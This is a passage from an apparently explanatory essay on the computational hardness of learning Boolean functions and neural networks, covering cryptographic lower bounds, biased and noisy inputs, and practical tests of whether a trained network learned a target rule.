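How much this matters depends on where the network will be used. An error rate of 0.8% may be acceptable if new cases resemble the old ones, but the same network gets a third of its decisions wrong if conditions start to fail half the time. The Hamming mixtures of Cornacchia and Mossel are an extreme version, in which the target itself follows a different parity on inputs that the biased stage almost never includes.

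So the original conclusion that training cannot instil such an objective is too strong. But success on skewed data is still poor evidence that a network has learned the objective itself.

### Hardness that chosen inputs cannot remove

Some functions stay hard to learn whatever inputs the trainer chooses. Kharitonov proved this for classes of small circuits in *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993), assuming that large Blum integers are hard to factor. A Blum integer is the product of two primes of equal length that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

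The proof uses a pseudorandom generator, a procedure whose output no efficient program can tell from coin flips. Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub invented this one, which works by repeated squaring. For example, starting with 4 and repeatedly squaring and keeping the remainder after dividing by 19 × 23 = 437 gives 4, 16, 256, 423, 196, 397, 289 and 54. The generator outputs the last binary digit of each number, here 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0.

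The function to be learned maps each position in this sequence to its digit. For example, position 5, counting from zero, has the label 1. Anyone who knows the factors of N can jump to any position without computing the earlier ones, and a small circuit can do the same after some preparation. A learner without the factors has only the digits at the positions it has tried.

If a learner could predict unseen digits better than chance, running it on a string of digits would show whether the string came from the generator or from coin flips, which nothing can predict better than chance. Such a test would give an efficient way to factor N. Letting the learner choose which positions to ask about does not help it, because each answer is only one more digit. The security proof covers only sequences of polynomial length, so Kharitonov makes the positions repeat, but only after more digits than the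 learner has time to read.

No efficient algorithm can predict every Boolean formula even slightly better than chance. These formulas combine bits with AND, OR and NOT. The same limit applies to threshold circuits of some constant depth, whose gates switch on when enough of their inputs are on.

This hardness holds on any non-trivial input distribution, if factoring is also hard for circuits of polynomial size. A distribution is trivial when random inputs repeat so often that a learner can succeed by memorising labels. The office's files are far from trivial, because with 100 independent facts that each hold 90% of the time, the probability that two random cases are identical is about two in a billion. The bias that reveals a parity therefore doesn't help in learning Boolean formulas as a class.

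The learner in this theorem may choose each input after seeing the earlier labels, so it could build any mixture or curriculum. The theorem therefore implies that selecting or ordering inputs without knowledge of the target cannot help. Medvedev and colleagues' negative result for general circuits relies on this theorem. Parities are also Boolean formulas, but a learner can find S from d chosen inputs. So we cannot infer from a function's hardness on uniform inputs whether it will stay hard when the data change.

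Kharitonov's result is weaker for constant-depth circuits made only of AND, OR and NOT gates. He proves it for uniform inputs, again letting the learner choose queries, and says he can extend it to some other non-trivial distributions but not to all of them. The result assumes that factoring takes time exponential in some power of the number's length, and the lower bound on learning time is quasi-polynomial, more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The bound could not be much higher, because an algorithm by Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan learns these circuits in quasi-polynomial time on uniform inputs.

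*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) describes Kharitonov's assumption for these circuits as relatively strong and notes that he did not specify the depth. The paper proves hardness at depths 2 and 3 under a different assumption, for learners that receive random examples instead of choosing inputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows, also under cryptographic assumptions, that constant-depth neural networks are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs even when the learner can choose its queries.

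These theorems are about classes of functions, so they do not show that any particular objective is unlearnable. The hard functions behave like ciphers with a secret key, so an objective that required predicting the output of such a cipher would be a natural candidate for an unlearnable one. Most objectives that people care about look nothing like this, though that is only an impression. The theorems also assume that the learner sees only final labels. Wies and colleagues showed that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if the learner also sees the value of every gate in the circuit that computes it.

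### Hardness that survives small random changes

Random shifts in the bits' means make juntas easy to learn, but Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) show in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that a little randomness often does not make neural networks easy to learn. In their setting, an adversary picks a target network, and random noise then alters every weight. The learner receives inputs labelled by the altered network and may use any efficient algorithm, not just gradient descent.

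Earlier work had shown that depth-2 networks are learnable in this setting when the inputs are Gaussian. Daniely and colleagues prove that depth-3 networks are not, under an assumption about another kind of generator, proposed by Oded Goldreich. The generator starts with n hidden random bits, picks many small groups of k positions at random, and applies the same fixed function to the bits in each group. The assumption is that, for a suitable function, no efficient program can reliably tell the outputs from coin flips, even if it knows the groups. One leading candidate combines a parity of some bits with a majority vote of others.

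To turn this into a learning problem, the proof makes the hidden bits part of the target network. Each input describes a group of positions, and its label is the generator's output for that group. A learner that could predict the labels for new groups would break the generator.

A group's description has k blocks of n bits, and each block has exactly one 0, which marks a position. If each bit is 0 with probability 1/n, a random block has this form about 37% of the time, so roughly an e^(−k) fraction of inputs describes a group. With balanced bits, an input would almost never describe a group. The proof for Gaussian inputs gets the same effect by treating very low values as zeros.

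Their second theorem uses similar ideas to show that a class of depth-2 networks is hard to learn even when the inputs are heavily biased. It adds noise to the inputs as well as the weights. Before the noise, each of the d input bits is 0 with probability 1/√d and 1 otherwise, so for d = 100 each bit is 1 in 90% of inputs, the same rate as in the office example.

The noise may be very small. An efficient algorithm is allowed more time as the noise shrinks, and in the depth-3 proof the noise almost never changes the input to any neuron by more than 1/2. This noise also differs from the random changes that help with juntas. Kalai and Teng shift how often each bit is +1, while Daniely and colleagues add noise to the individual inputs without changing those frequencies. The theorems of Daniely and colleagues show that slight imprecision in the weights and inputs does not, in general, remove the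 hardness. They leave open whether a trainer who could choose the inputs would do better on the same networks.

### Checking whether a theorem applies

To apply any of these bounds to an objective, we first have to decide what counts as an input bit. In the office's files each condition is a recorded fact, but in text or images the network may have to compute the condition from the input. If a pretrained network already computes the product of two of the five conditions, the five-bit parity becomes a four-bit parity over its features.

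The next step is to measure how each feature covaries with the label. In a sample of m cases, random error is around 1/√m, and testing 100 features at once requires a threshold three or four times that. With 10,000 cases, a covariance must exceed roughly 0.035 to be distinguishable from noise. The five conditions would be easy to detect if each held 90% of the time, barely detectable at 75%, and undetectable at 60%.

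If no single feature gives a clear signal, the same test on pairs and triples shows how many conditions are balanced. A clear signal at low order means the premise of the parity theorems is false for this dataset. Finding no signal is weaker evidence that the premise is true, because the network may use features that nobody measured.

When features depend on one another, the test needs Chandrasekaran and Klivans's correction, which compares only cases that match on the values of a feature's neighbours. This takes a lot of data, because it splits the cases into many groups, some of them rare. A feature with three neighbours has eight groups, and if each neighbour fails independently 10% of the time, the group in which all three fail contains one case in a thousand.

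If someone can label new inputs, a more direct test is to take one case, change a single fact and see whether the decision changes. For the office's rule, 100 such changes identify all five conditions. For other rules, the test has to start from several cases, because a relevant fact may affect the decision only in combination with certain other facts. An objective that can be identified this way may still be hard to learn from the existing data, but better data can remove that difficulty.

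Abbe and Sandon's bound depends on the average squared correlation between two random targets. For five-bit parities on 100 uniform bits, this average is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. If each bit is instead +1 with probability 0.9, it is about 0.016. The bound could then rule out learning only if J/σ, the ratio of accumulated gradients to noise, were below about 1.4, compared with 47 for uniform inputs. Batch size also matters, because Abbe and Sandon's proof that SGD can in principle learn anything efficiently learnable fails for large batches.

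*An Initial Alignment between Neural Network and Target is Needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) defines another measure, initial alignment, which is how much an untrained network already has in common with a Boolean target. If this alignment is negligible, noisy gradient descent cannot learn the target in polynomial time. The theorem assumes independent random starting weights, so it applies to training from scratch and not to fine-tuning. It also doesn't guarantee that a network with noticeable alignment will learn the target.

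To test whether learning depends on the low-order signals, an experimenter can resample the data to remove the known covariances, keep everything else as similar as possible, and train again. If learning stalls, the original data were supplying the easy signal. The main risk, which Quirke and Belrose's experiments on images show, is that editing the data may introduce new traces of the label.

Finally, someone has to test the trained network on inputs that were rare in its training data. For the office, a few hundred constructed cases with three, four or five failures would distinguish the true rule from every simpler rule in the table above. A random test set of 1,000 ordinary cases would contain about nine such cases.
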